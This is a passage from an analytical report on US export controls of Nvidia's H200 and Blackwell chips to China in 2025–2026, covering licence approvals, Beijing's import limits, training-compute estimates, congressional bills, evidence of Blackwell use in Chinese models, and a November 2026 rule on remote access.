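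Beijing's refusal of the H20 is poor evidence about how Chinese companies would have behaved if the US had never cut them off. By August 2025 they had been through three years of tightening controls, including a ban on the H20 itself four months earlier, and they had good reason not to rely on an American supplier. The refusal is much better evidence about what sales could achieve after 2022.

Beijing's position has since hardened, and Chinese officials no longer publicly press for the sales that were supposed to make their country dependent. Xi Jinping regularly raised the export controls in his talks with Biden, but China's announcement of the results of his September 2026 summit with Trump did not mention them. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Beijing had grown more confident in its own chips, according to a South China Morning Post article that The Korea Times republished. Paul Triolo,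 a technology policy consultant, suggested that neither government wanted to be seen making a concession.

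## The H200 chip, 2025–2026: how much computing power sales would add

The H20 was a poor chip for training models, which limited what China could gain from buying it. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell Chinese companies the H200, whose TPP is about 6.7 times as high. US officials later approved exports of nearly 880,000 H200s and similar chips, but Beijing let few of them onto the mainland, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping them. While the H20 debate had been mainly about dependence, critics of the H200 decision worried more about how much the added computing power would help Chinese developers and the Chinese armed forces.

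### The approval and its conditions

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds.

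Jensen Huang had lobbied for access to the Chinese market for months. Tom's Hardware reports in *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* that officials had also come to fear that sweeping bans were speeding up Chinese chipmaking. They hoped to slow China's push for chip independence by selling the H200, and to protect the American lead by holding back Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

The rule that BIS issued in January 2026 moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review, subject to four conditions, which Financial Express lists:

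- The sale must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers.
- An independent tester in the United States must verify the chips' performance and security.

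The 25% payment is a separate tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, Nvidia sends them to the United States for inspection, and customs officials collect the tariff there before the chips go on to China.

The volume cap is fairly loose because it allows China one chip for every two that American customers get, and it rises with American purchases. John Moolenaar had proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's, which would have counted the chips China already had. The screening condition leaves much of the checking to the buyers.

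The day after BIS released the rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called the sales a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). But Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses also played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI. Critics who think China is behind because it lacks chips can consistently hold both views.

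Jeffrey Kessler of BIS defended the rule, saying that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

### What Washington approved and Beijing let in

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, or about 26%. Licence records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish these in November 2026.

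Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* give figures for some of the largest and best-known buyers, including their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 150,000 |
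| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | | | 43,000 |
| BYD | | | 4,000 |

Reuters had reported ten approved buyers. A later New York Times investigation, which Lau and colleagues summarise, found about two dozen approved companies, counting those that assemble servers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, questioned "whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". Nvidia said its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

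Chinese buyers needed Beijing's approval as well as a licence from Washington. After Trump's announcement, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what they would use them for. Tom's Hardware reports that the officials considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips. The companies had good reason to want H200s. "The training of leading Chinese AI models still relies on Nvidia cards," said Zhang Yuchun of SuperCloud, a Chinese cloud company.

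None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Deliveries were still negligible in July, and both governments were scrutinising the trade, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

Beijing relaxed its block in August and began to license imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply the power to run them.

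By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The Chinese government was therefore keeping out far more computing power than it let in, at a time when China's leading AI developers were short of chips. It may have wanted to protect sales of Chinese chips while giving the strongest developers just enough foreign chips to continue their work.

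Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200, and Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. Dario Amodei's valuation of DeepSeek's Hopper chips works out at $20,000 each. At that price, the quarter's sales would be about 120,000 chips, probably only a fraction of the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

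### Huang's departure and the halt

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer, and US authorities were investigating whether it had diverted chips to China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned four days later. He has since said he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy or that Megaspeed had diverted chips, according to TheWrap's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Faces Congress, Denies Company Violated Export Laws*. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him.

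On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China" and that its sales forecast did not include any. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

Huang was out of office for only 11 days. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and they did so on 23 November, before the board had finished its investigation. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress as lawmakers move forward* (2026).

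Congress questioned Huang twice in the first week of December. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes him telling senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He denied that Nvidia had broken export laws. Moolenaar said the testimony of Huang and Nvidia's general counsel showed a disregard for national security that had "endangered America's lead in the AI race".

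### What the chips could train

The computing power available for a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run, times the utilisation, which is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could supply

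600,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

That is three to four times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4. The same number of H20s would supply about 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Training with 8-bit numbers could nearly double both figures, but developers usually need higher precision for some of the work.

No one could realistically carry out this run. The chips were meant for competing companies, none of which is known to have had an allowance of more than about 100,000 from Nvidia. At up to 700 watts each, all the chips together would need up to 420 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, more than the city housing them could supply. Engineers would have to connect them all to work on one model and keep the run going as individual chips failed. The companies also need chips to serve their users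 and try out new methods.

Smaller numbers of chips give a better idea of what sales could do:

| H200s used for 90 days | Operations at 40% utilisation | Comparison with Epoch's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 (a typical large Nvidia licence) | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Nearly half of Grok 4 |
| 10,000 (what several companies obtained) | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Twice Alibaba's Qwen3-Max |

Even Beijing's small allowances could therefore matter. With 10,000 H200s, a company could train a model on the scale of Qwen3-Max in about six weeks, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took less than half as much computing power as Qwen3-Max. Chinese developers already had enough chips to train those models, however. A full licence for 75,000 H200s would be a much bigger change, because a company could then attempt a run about 15 times as large as Qwen3-Max.

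The H200 would also help with running models. It is only slightly faster than the H20 for a single user, but its greater computing power makes it several times as useful to a company that has millions of users or runs many copies of a model to write code.

### How far sales would shrink the lead

The effect of H200 sales on the American lead can be roughly estimated by starting from the earlier calculation based on DIGITIMES's forecast for 2026. In that calculation, Chinese companies ship 2.12 million high-end chips, and everyone else's chips provide about 27 times as much computing power.

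Now suppose that an H200 is worth two Chinese chips, since it does about twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as Huawei's 950DT. Suppose also that AMD's chips are as good as the H200, and that none of the chips sold to China takes the place of a Chinese one. Each sale then moves computing power from the rest of the world's supply to China's:

| Foreign chips sold to China | Increase in China's new supply | Rest of the world's advantage in new supply |
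|---|---|---|
| None | | 27 to 1 |
| 600,000 (the number in Hong Kong) | 57% | 17 to 1 |
| 880,000 (the number approved) | 83% | 14 to 1 |
| 3.4 million (the number requested) | 320% | 6 to 1 |

These ratios overstate the American lead. They cover only one year's chips, count all of the rest of the world's chips as American, and omit the chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad. If some H200s replaced Huawei chips, sales would add less than the table shows, although Huawei's inability to meet demand suggests that few would.

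Both sides can find support in these numbers. The approved sales would nearly double China's new supply of computing power, but the rest of the world would still get about 14 times as much. That advantage is reassuring if the main concern is who can train the largest model. But some dangers depend on how much computing power China has, regardless of how much the United States has. For example, a Chinese military project that needs 20,000 chips is no worse off because American companies own millions.

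The extra supply can also be turned into time, with the formula that gave the delay from state safety laws. If a developer's computing power grows fivefold a year and then rises by a further 57% all at once, it reaches each level of computing power earlier by

ln 1.57 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.28 years,

or a little over three months. With threefold growth it gains about five months. This assumes that Chinese developers share the new chips out in the same way as their existing ones. The gain in the quality of their models would probably be smaller, because models also improve through better methods, which more chips do not provide directly.

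Still, three months is a large part of a four-to-eight-month lead, and Scott Alexander estimated the effect of the state safety laws at about two days. Trump warned that China would "easily catch us" without a single federal standard, but the chip sales he approved could have helped China much more than the state laws did. Someone who believes the lead is small and worth protecting has more reason to worry about the chips than about the state laws.

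### The argument about military use

BIS based the original 2022 controls largely on the danger that advanced chips would help the Chinese military. Mast makes the same argument against selling H200s to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he calls these firms "Chinese military companies" and the chips "the cutting edge of warfare".

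Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after they had their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). So the Commerce Department did not necessarily ignore the designation in those cases, though the reasons for it may already have been known. A listing is also weaker evidence than a record of particular chips going to the army.

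Mast does not think he needs such a record. China's government encourages civilian and military industries to share technology, so he treats computing power sold for civilian use as available for military use too. "I jump to the conclusion that it also goes there for military use," he said in June, as quoted in Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026).

This is a reasonable assumption about what China's government could do, since Tencent could hardly refuse it access to a data centre. It is less useful for judging how much difference the H200 would make. The armed forces could probably cover modest needs with Chinese or smuggled chips, even without legal sales. They would gain most from large-scale sales if they wanted to train very large models themselves, or if commercial developers built better models that the military could adopt. In the second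 case, the military argument, like the argument about the lead, depends on how much better Chinese models would become.

Mast also said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that advanced AI chips "drive everything taking place on the battlefields in Iran, Russia, and Ukraine". That is too broad as an argument about the H200. The chip runs in data centres, not drones, but it could help analyse intelligence, plan operations or train models that later run on smaller chips.

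The conditions in the January rule do little to prevent these uses. Testing a chip in the United States measures its speed but doesn't identify who will use it, and a buyer that screens its customers cannot easily refuse its own government.

After a classified briefing in April 2026, Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race". The committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) names the CIA and the National Security Agency among those who briefed them. The agencies may have given them good evidence, but outsiders cannot check it, and Mast had been campaigning for tighter controls for months.

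### The case for selling

Huang has argued for sales mainly on the basis of market share. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" in an April 2026 podcast. He makes the familiar argument that a ban would speed up the development of rival chips. He also cites American revenue, but the $2.4 billion from licensed sales was only about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter. Its net income was $65.3 billion, so it could pay for its research without sales to China.

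The revenue might have been much larger if Beijing had let in all the chips that companies wanted to buy. At $20,000 each, 3.4 million chips would bring in $68 billion. But selling that many would also reduce the rest of the world's advantage to about six to one, so the commercial case for sales becomes strong only at volumes where the security case against them is also strongest.

Another argument is that sales give Washington leverage, because it can offer export licences in negotiations and withhold them later. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks took this view of the H200 in January 2026, when he endorsed a post that said a bill to restrict chip sales "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China".

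Chip sales give the United States leverage only while China wants more chips, because those already delivered will work for years. Beijing weakened that leverage by refusing most of the chips. Negotiations can also restrain the United States. Gregory Meeks complained in July that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He said Trump had turned the controls into "a bargaining chip", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

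Supporters of sales can also point out that the H200 is no longer new. It was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved it and two generations behind by November 2026, when Rubin was Nvidia's top line. The American lead in hardware therefore grew while the two governments argued over licences. But the H200's value to a Chinese company depends on what else that company can buy, and the chip would still be a big improvement on Huawei's forthcoming 950DT.

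If Nvidia had to make H200s for Tencent instead of newer chips for American companies, selling to China would reduce America's computing power as well as raise China's. Advanced chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Nvidia was already giving H200 production low priority so it could make more Blackwell chips. BIS tried to address this problem through its condition on American supply.

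### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to give American companies the right to buy advanced chips before Nvidia or AMD could sell them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The bill would have addressed the worry about American supply but still allowed sales of any chips left over. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the defence law for fiscal 2026.

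Banks reminded Huang of this at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, after Huang said that American companies should get the best chips. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill. Huang replied that he did not know the bill's details, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump approved the H200. His first version treated chip exports somewhat like arms sales. It covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). It also gave Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. Sacks opposed the bill, but Mast's committee approved it by 42 votes to two in January, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports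 to China*.

The 30-day review would have been a weak check on its own. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he would be unlikely to sign one against a sale he had approved. Eastland reports that the newer, simpler version would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.

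That version appears not to restrict the H200, which is less advanced than Blackwell. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the bill would mostly write his own limit into law and make it harder for him to change his mind. Opponents of the H200 sales would get much less than they asked for.

To counter smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* notes that Nvidia had built location software by December 2025 but opposed making location checks compulsory. On 30 November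 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software.

Tracking would help show whether a chip sold to Singapore had moved to Shenzhen, but it would not stop an H200 that Tencent had bought legally from being used to run a model for the Chinese military.

| Bill | Main provision | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI | First refusal for American buyers | Dropped from the fiscal 2026 defence law |
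| AI OVERWATCH | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security | Location or inventory tracking for exported chips | Cleared for the fiscal 2027 defence bill, not yet law |

The two surviving bills gained most of their momentum from the scandal around Huang. On 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated him, the House's version of the defence bill still had no comparable chip limits. Ten days later Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to add both bills, and a third on chipmaking equipment, to the defence bill. No new information about Chinese AI emerged in those ten days that would explain the change. Both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and Trump would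 have to sign it.

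## Distillation, rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies released their strongest models in 2026, when Beijing let few H200s onto the mainland. American officials and AI companies explained this in two ways that gave little credit to Chinese engineers. They said Chinese developers were copying American models and using American chips they could not legally import. The public evidence for the second claim is much stronger. In November BIS issued a rule to keep Chinese companies from renting large numbers of these chips abroad.

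### Copying American models

In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were complaining that Chinese start-ups were distilling their models, meaning training on the models' answers, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The best evidence would be the American companies' records of who sent which queries, which outsiders cannot freely examine. The complaints may well be true, but all three companies have an interest in making them because they compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls.

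DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives some idea of how much ability distillation can transfer. The company's researchers trained a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on about 800,000 examples they had prepared with R1. It then scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%. When they instead trained the small model by trial and error, as they had trained R1-Zero, it reached only 47%.

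A company copying OpenAI would probably gain less than the small model did, because OpenAI hid o1's chains of reasoning, while DeepSeek could give the small model R1's in full. The small model also performed worse than R1, which fits the view that copying helps a follower keep up but not overtake.

It is still unclear how much of China's progress came from distillation. Chinese models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which could mean they copied answers without the underlying skill, but tuning for public tests would have the same effect. A good test would compare the same model trained with and without the outputs of American models, and only the Chinese developers can do that with their own models. Chip controls would not do much about distillation, but American companies can restrict it by blocking suspicious accounts.

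### Traces of Blackwell chips

American officials also made accusations about chips. In early 2026 a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300s, a Blackwell chip, and of using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Neither accusation came with technical evidence that outsiders could check.

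On 12 November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published some. His method relies on the numbers a model contains before training begins. Software generates these random-looking values from a single number, called a seed, and the same seed and settings always produce the same values. A chip divides this work among many parallel threads, and the number of threads determines where each value ends up.

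Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 threads share the work, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If there are 40, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Real chips have far more threads, up to 2,048 for each of their processing units:

| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper generation) | 132 | 270,336 |
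| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for any that would reproduce the unchanged values.

He found Blackwell layouts in six models that four Chinese companies had released since April: DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies had Hopper layouts.

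The clearest result is for V4 Flash. DePue ran the standard software on a real B300 and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights exactly. Another 16 were very similar, and training had partly changed the remaining eight, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none of them. For DeepSeek's older V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. This fits DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s for V3, since the H800 and H100 both belong to the Hopper generation.

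### How reliable the match is

A search through six trillion combinations will turn up some good matches by luck. DePue used a statistical model to estimate that the best lucky match would be about eight standard deviations above random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). That is reassuring, but the sample is small. A method that was wrong for one model in nine would still get all 24 right about 6% of the time.

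Other hardware with the same layout is a more likely source of error. DePue showed that AMD's MI300X could imitate Blackwell if someone switched off about half of its 304 processing units. He used small numerical differences to rule this out for V4 Flash, and he thinks it very unlikely for the other five models because there would be little reason to set up a chip that way. The AMD chip also needs a licence for export to China, so even this explanation would mean the developers had used restricted American hardware.

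Outside checks are limited so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them, and their employers compete with the companies he studied. He published his code, but as of 14 November the public version covered only five sets of weights, without V4 Pro or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

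Even a perfect match identifies only the hardware that generated the starting values. A developer could create a model on one cluster and train it on another, though it would have little reason to switch if the first was faster. The report claims only that the match "supports, without proving" that Blackwell chips also did the training, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). But Financial Express opened its article by saying the study had found that the models "were trained" on Blackwell.

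### What Blackwell may have changed

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips the developers would have needed, based on each model's size and the amount of training data. It put V4 Pro at 3,000 Blackwell chips and Kimi K3 at 4,500, running for two to three months. The group says it is not confident in these numbers. If the one for Kimi K3 is right, 90 days of training at 40% utilisation would yield

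4,500 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released only six months earlier. Until then, Moonshot's modest growth in computing power had seemed to support Dario Amodei's prediction that Chinese developers would struggle to scale up. Kimi K3 suggests that they could scale up once they got better American chips.

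But Blackwell was not essential for staying within months of the frontier. The latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still had Hopper layouts, and Zhipu's GLM models are among the best in China. These companies were also using American chips, but DePue's method cannot distinguish a legally bought H800 from a smuggled H100. One exception is Meituan, which says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on AI chips it developed itself.

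This is good evidence that most leading Chinese developers still depended on Nvidia in 2026. Supporters of export controls can say that Chinese companies would not go to such trouble for American chips if Chinese ones were good enough. Critics can reply that the companies got the chips anyway. How much the controls still achieved depends on how many chips the companies got, and a few thousand per model is far fewer than the largest American developers use.

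### Smuggled or rented

DePue's study cannot show whether a developer smuggled its chips or rented them, because a chip leaves the same pattern in Inner Mongolia as in Thailand. The distinction mattered because smuggling was plainly illegal, while renting seemed legal. Two days before the new rule came out, Tom's Hardware wrote in *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* that, as far as it could tell, Chinese companies could lawfully rent Blackwell chips abroad.

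Both routes were large. According to Outlook India, Epoch AI found that trade figures were consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported a plan, costing more than $2.5 billion, to install 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to rent.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Huang scandal, is accused of both smuggling and hidden rentals. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and the government has confirmed a criminal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, but The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce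 Department's permission.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that the claims about it lack "verifiable evidence". Singapore investigated the company and Alice Huang, its former chief executive, and found too little evidence that she had committed a crime. The Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that in mid-November the US Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy.

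### What the new rule requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review (2026), its central provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so the rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance.

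An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

According to a second National Law Review (2026) article, 334 of the newer B200s would also cross the threshold. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large job among several linked sites.

Suppliers must also collect a data centre's own checks on the customers who rent its chips, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

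The duties continue after delivery. A Malaysian operator that has owned its chips for a year would need permission to give a large Chinese customer access to them, even though the chips would not move. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so Chinese companies could still rent large clusters with its approval.

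The rule makes an exception for computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests items such as products or videos. The operator or supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception would suit a company like ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, but it excludes any system that generates new content. Because the same chips can run both kinds of system, a false report would be hard to detect without monitoring what the chips are running.

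To curb smuggling, BIS also now requires companies to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The Commerce Department may penalise other countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates is subject to a separate licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

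Further changes make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, as Sophgo and PowerAir had done for Huawei. The changes could also disrupt business in friendly countries. Israeli chip designers, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule and need individual approval, according to Holland & Knight.

At the same time, BIS formally ended Biden's Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. This removed the worldwide licence requirement, the tiers of countries and the control on the weights of advanced closed models. The replacement is stricter in one respect, because the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. Both rules kept the older restrictions on Chinese companies.

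### What a Chinese company could still do

The training formula gives a sense of how much computing power the threshold allows. At 40% utilisation, 750 H200s running for 90 days yield

750 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

| Model | Compared with that run | Time needed on 750 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 1.3 times | just under 4 months |
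| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 2.5 times | 7 to 8 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 9 times | over 2 years |

A Chinese company could therefore rent, without a licence, enough chips to train a model like V3, but not enough to train one that competes with the best models of 2026. If Unemployment Labs is right about Kimi K3, Moonshot used a cluster of about 160 million TPP, or 13 times the threshold. ByteDance's reported 36,000 chips in Malaysia would come to more than 100 times the threshold.

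These companies have some ways around the rule. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never left the country, so a Chinese company could rent them from an American one. Running finished models for users is also easier to spread across unconnected sites than training is, so a company might rent just under the limit from each of many unrelated operators. BIS could still notify a supplier that a particular arrangement needs a licence. The rule also does not cover chips already smuggled into China.

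### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS had long told cloud companies that selling computing power was not itself an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), but it did not ban rentals in general.

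BIS tries to keep the new rule within export law by regulating the chip instead of the service. It argues that a data centre "transfers" a chip when it switches from a permitted use to a forbidden one, and the law does cover transfers within a foreign country. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that this argument is enough to support every part of the rule. The firm notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed that power. Congress has not passed the bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, now part of the negotiations over the defence bill, could give some of the restrictions a firmer legal basis.

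BIS also claims that a rule from October 2023 already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's second article mocks this as a ban that supposedly existed for three years without anyone noticing. BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Few are likely to be eager to, since they could argue that they relied on BIS's own advice about cloud computing.

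### A rule from outside the Commerce Department

BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, but its announcement said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Three days before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department on television for weak oversight of chip exports. He said several agencies had spent months asking Commerce to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to Standart's *Скандалът Nvidia трещи! Нови разкрития*.

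DePue's study came out only four days before the 132-page rule, so it can hardly have prompted it. Officials had been making similar claims about Blackwell since February, and lawyers had long expected a rule on rentals. The scandal around Jensen Huang probably affected the timing more than any new estimate of Chinese ability, because it gave Bessent's side a public reason to overrule Commerce. But the rule makes sense only if Chinese developers gain a lot from American chips, and DePue's findings support that premise.

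Beijing has warned Washington not to use the Huang affair as a pretext for a technological blockade. It could also let the H200s waiting in Hong Kong onto the mainland as an alternative to rented chips, but it has so far made little use of this option.

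## How beliefs about a rival affect safety

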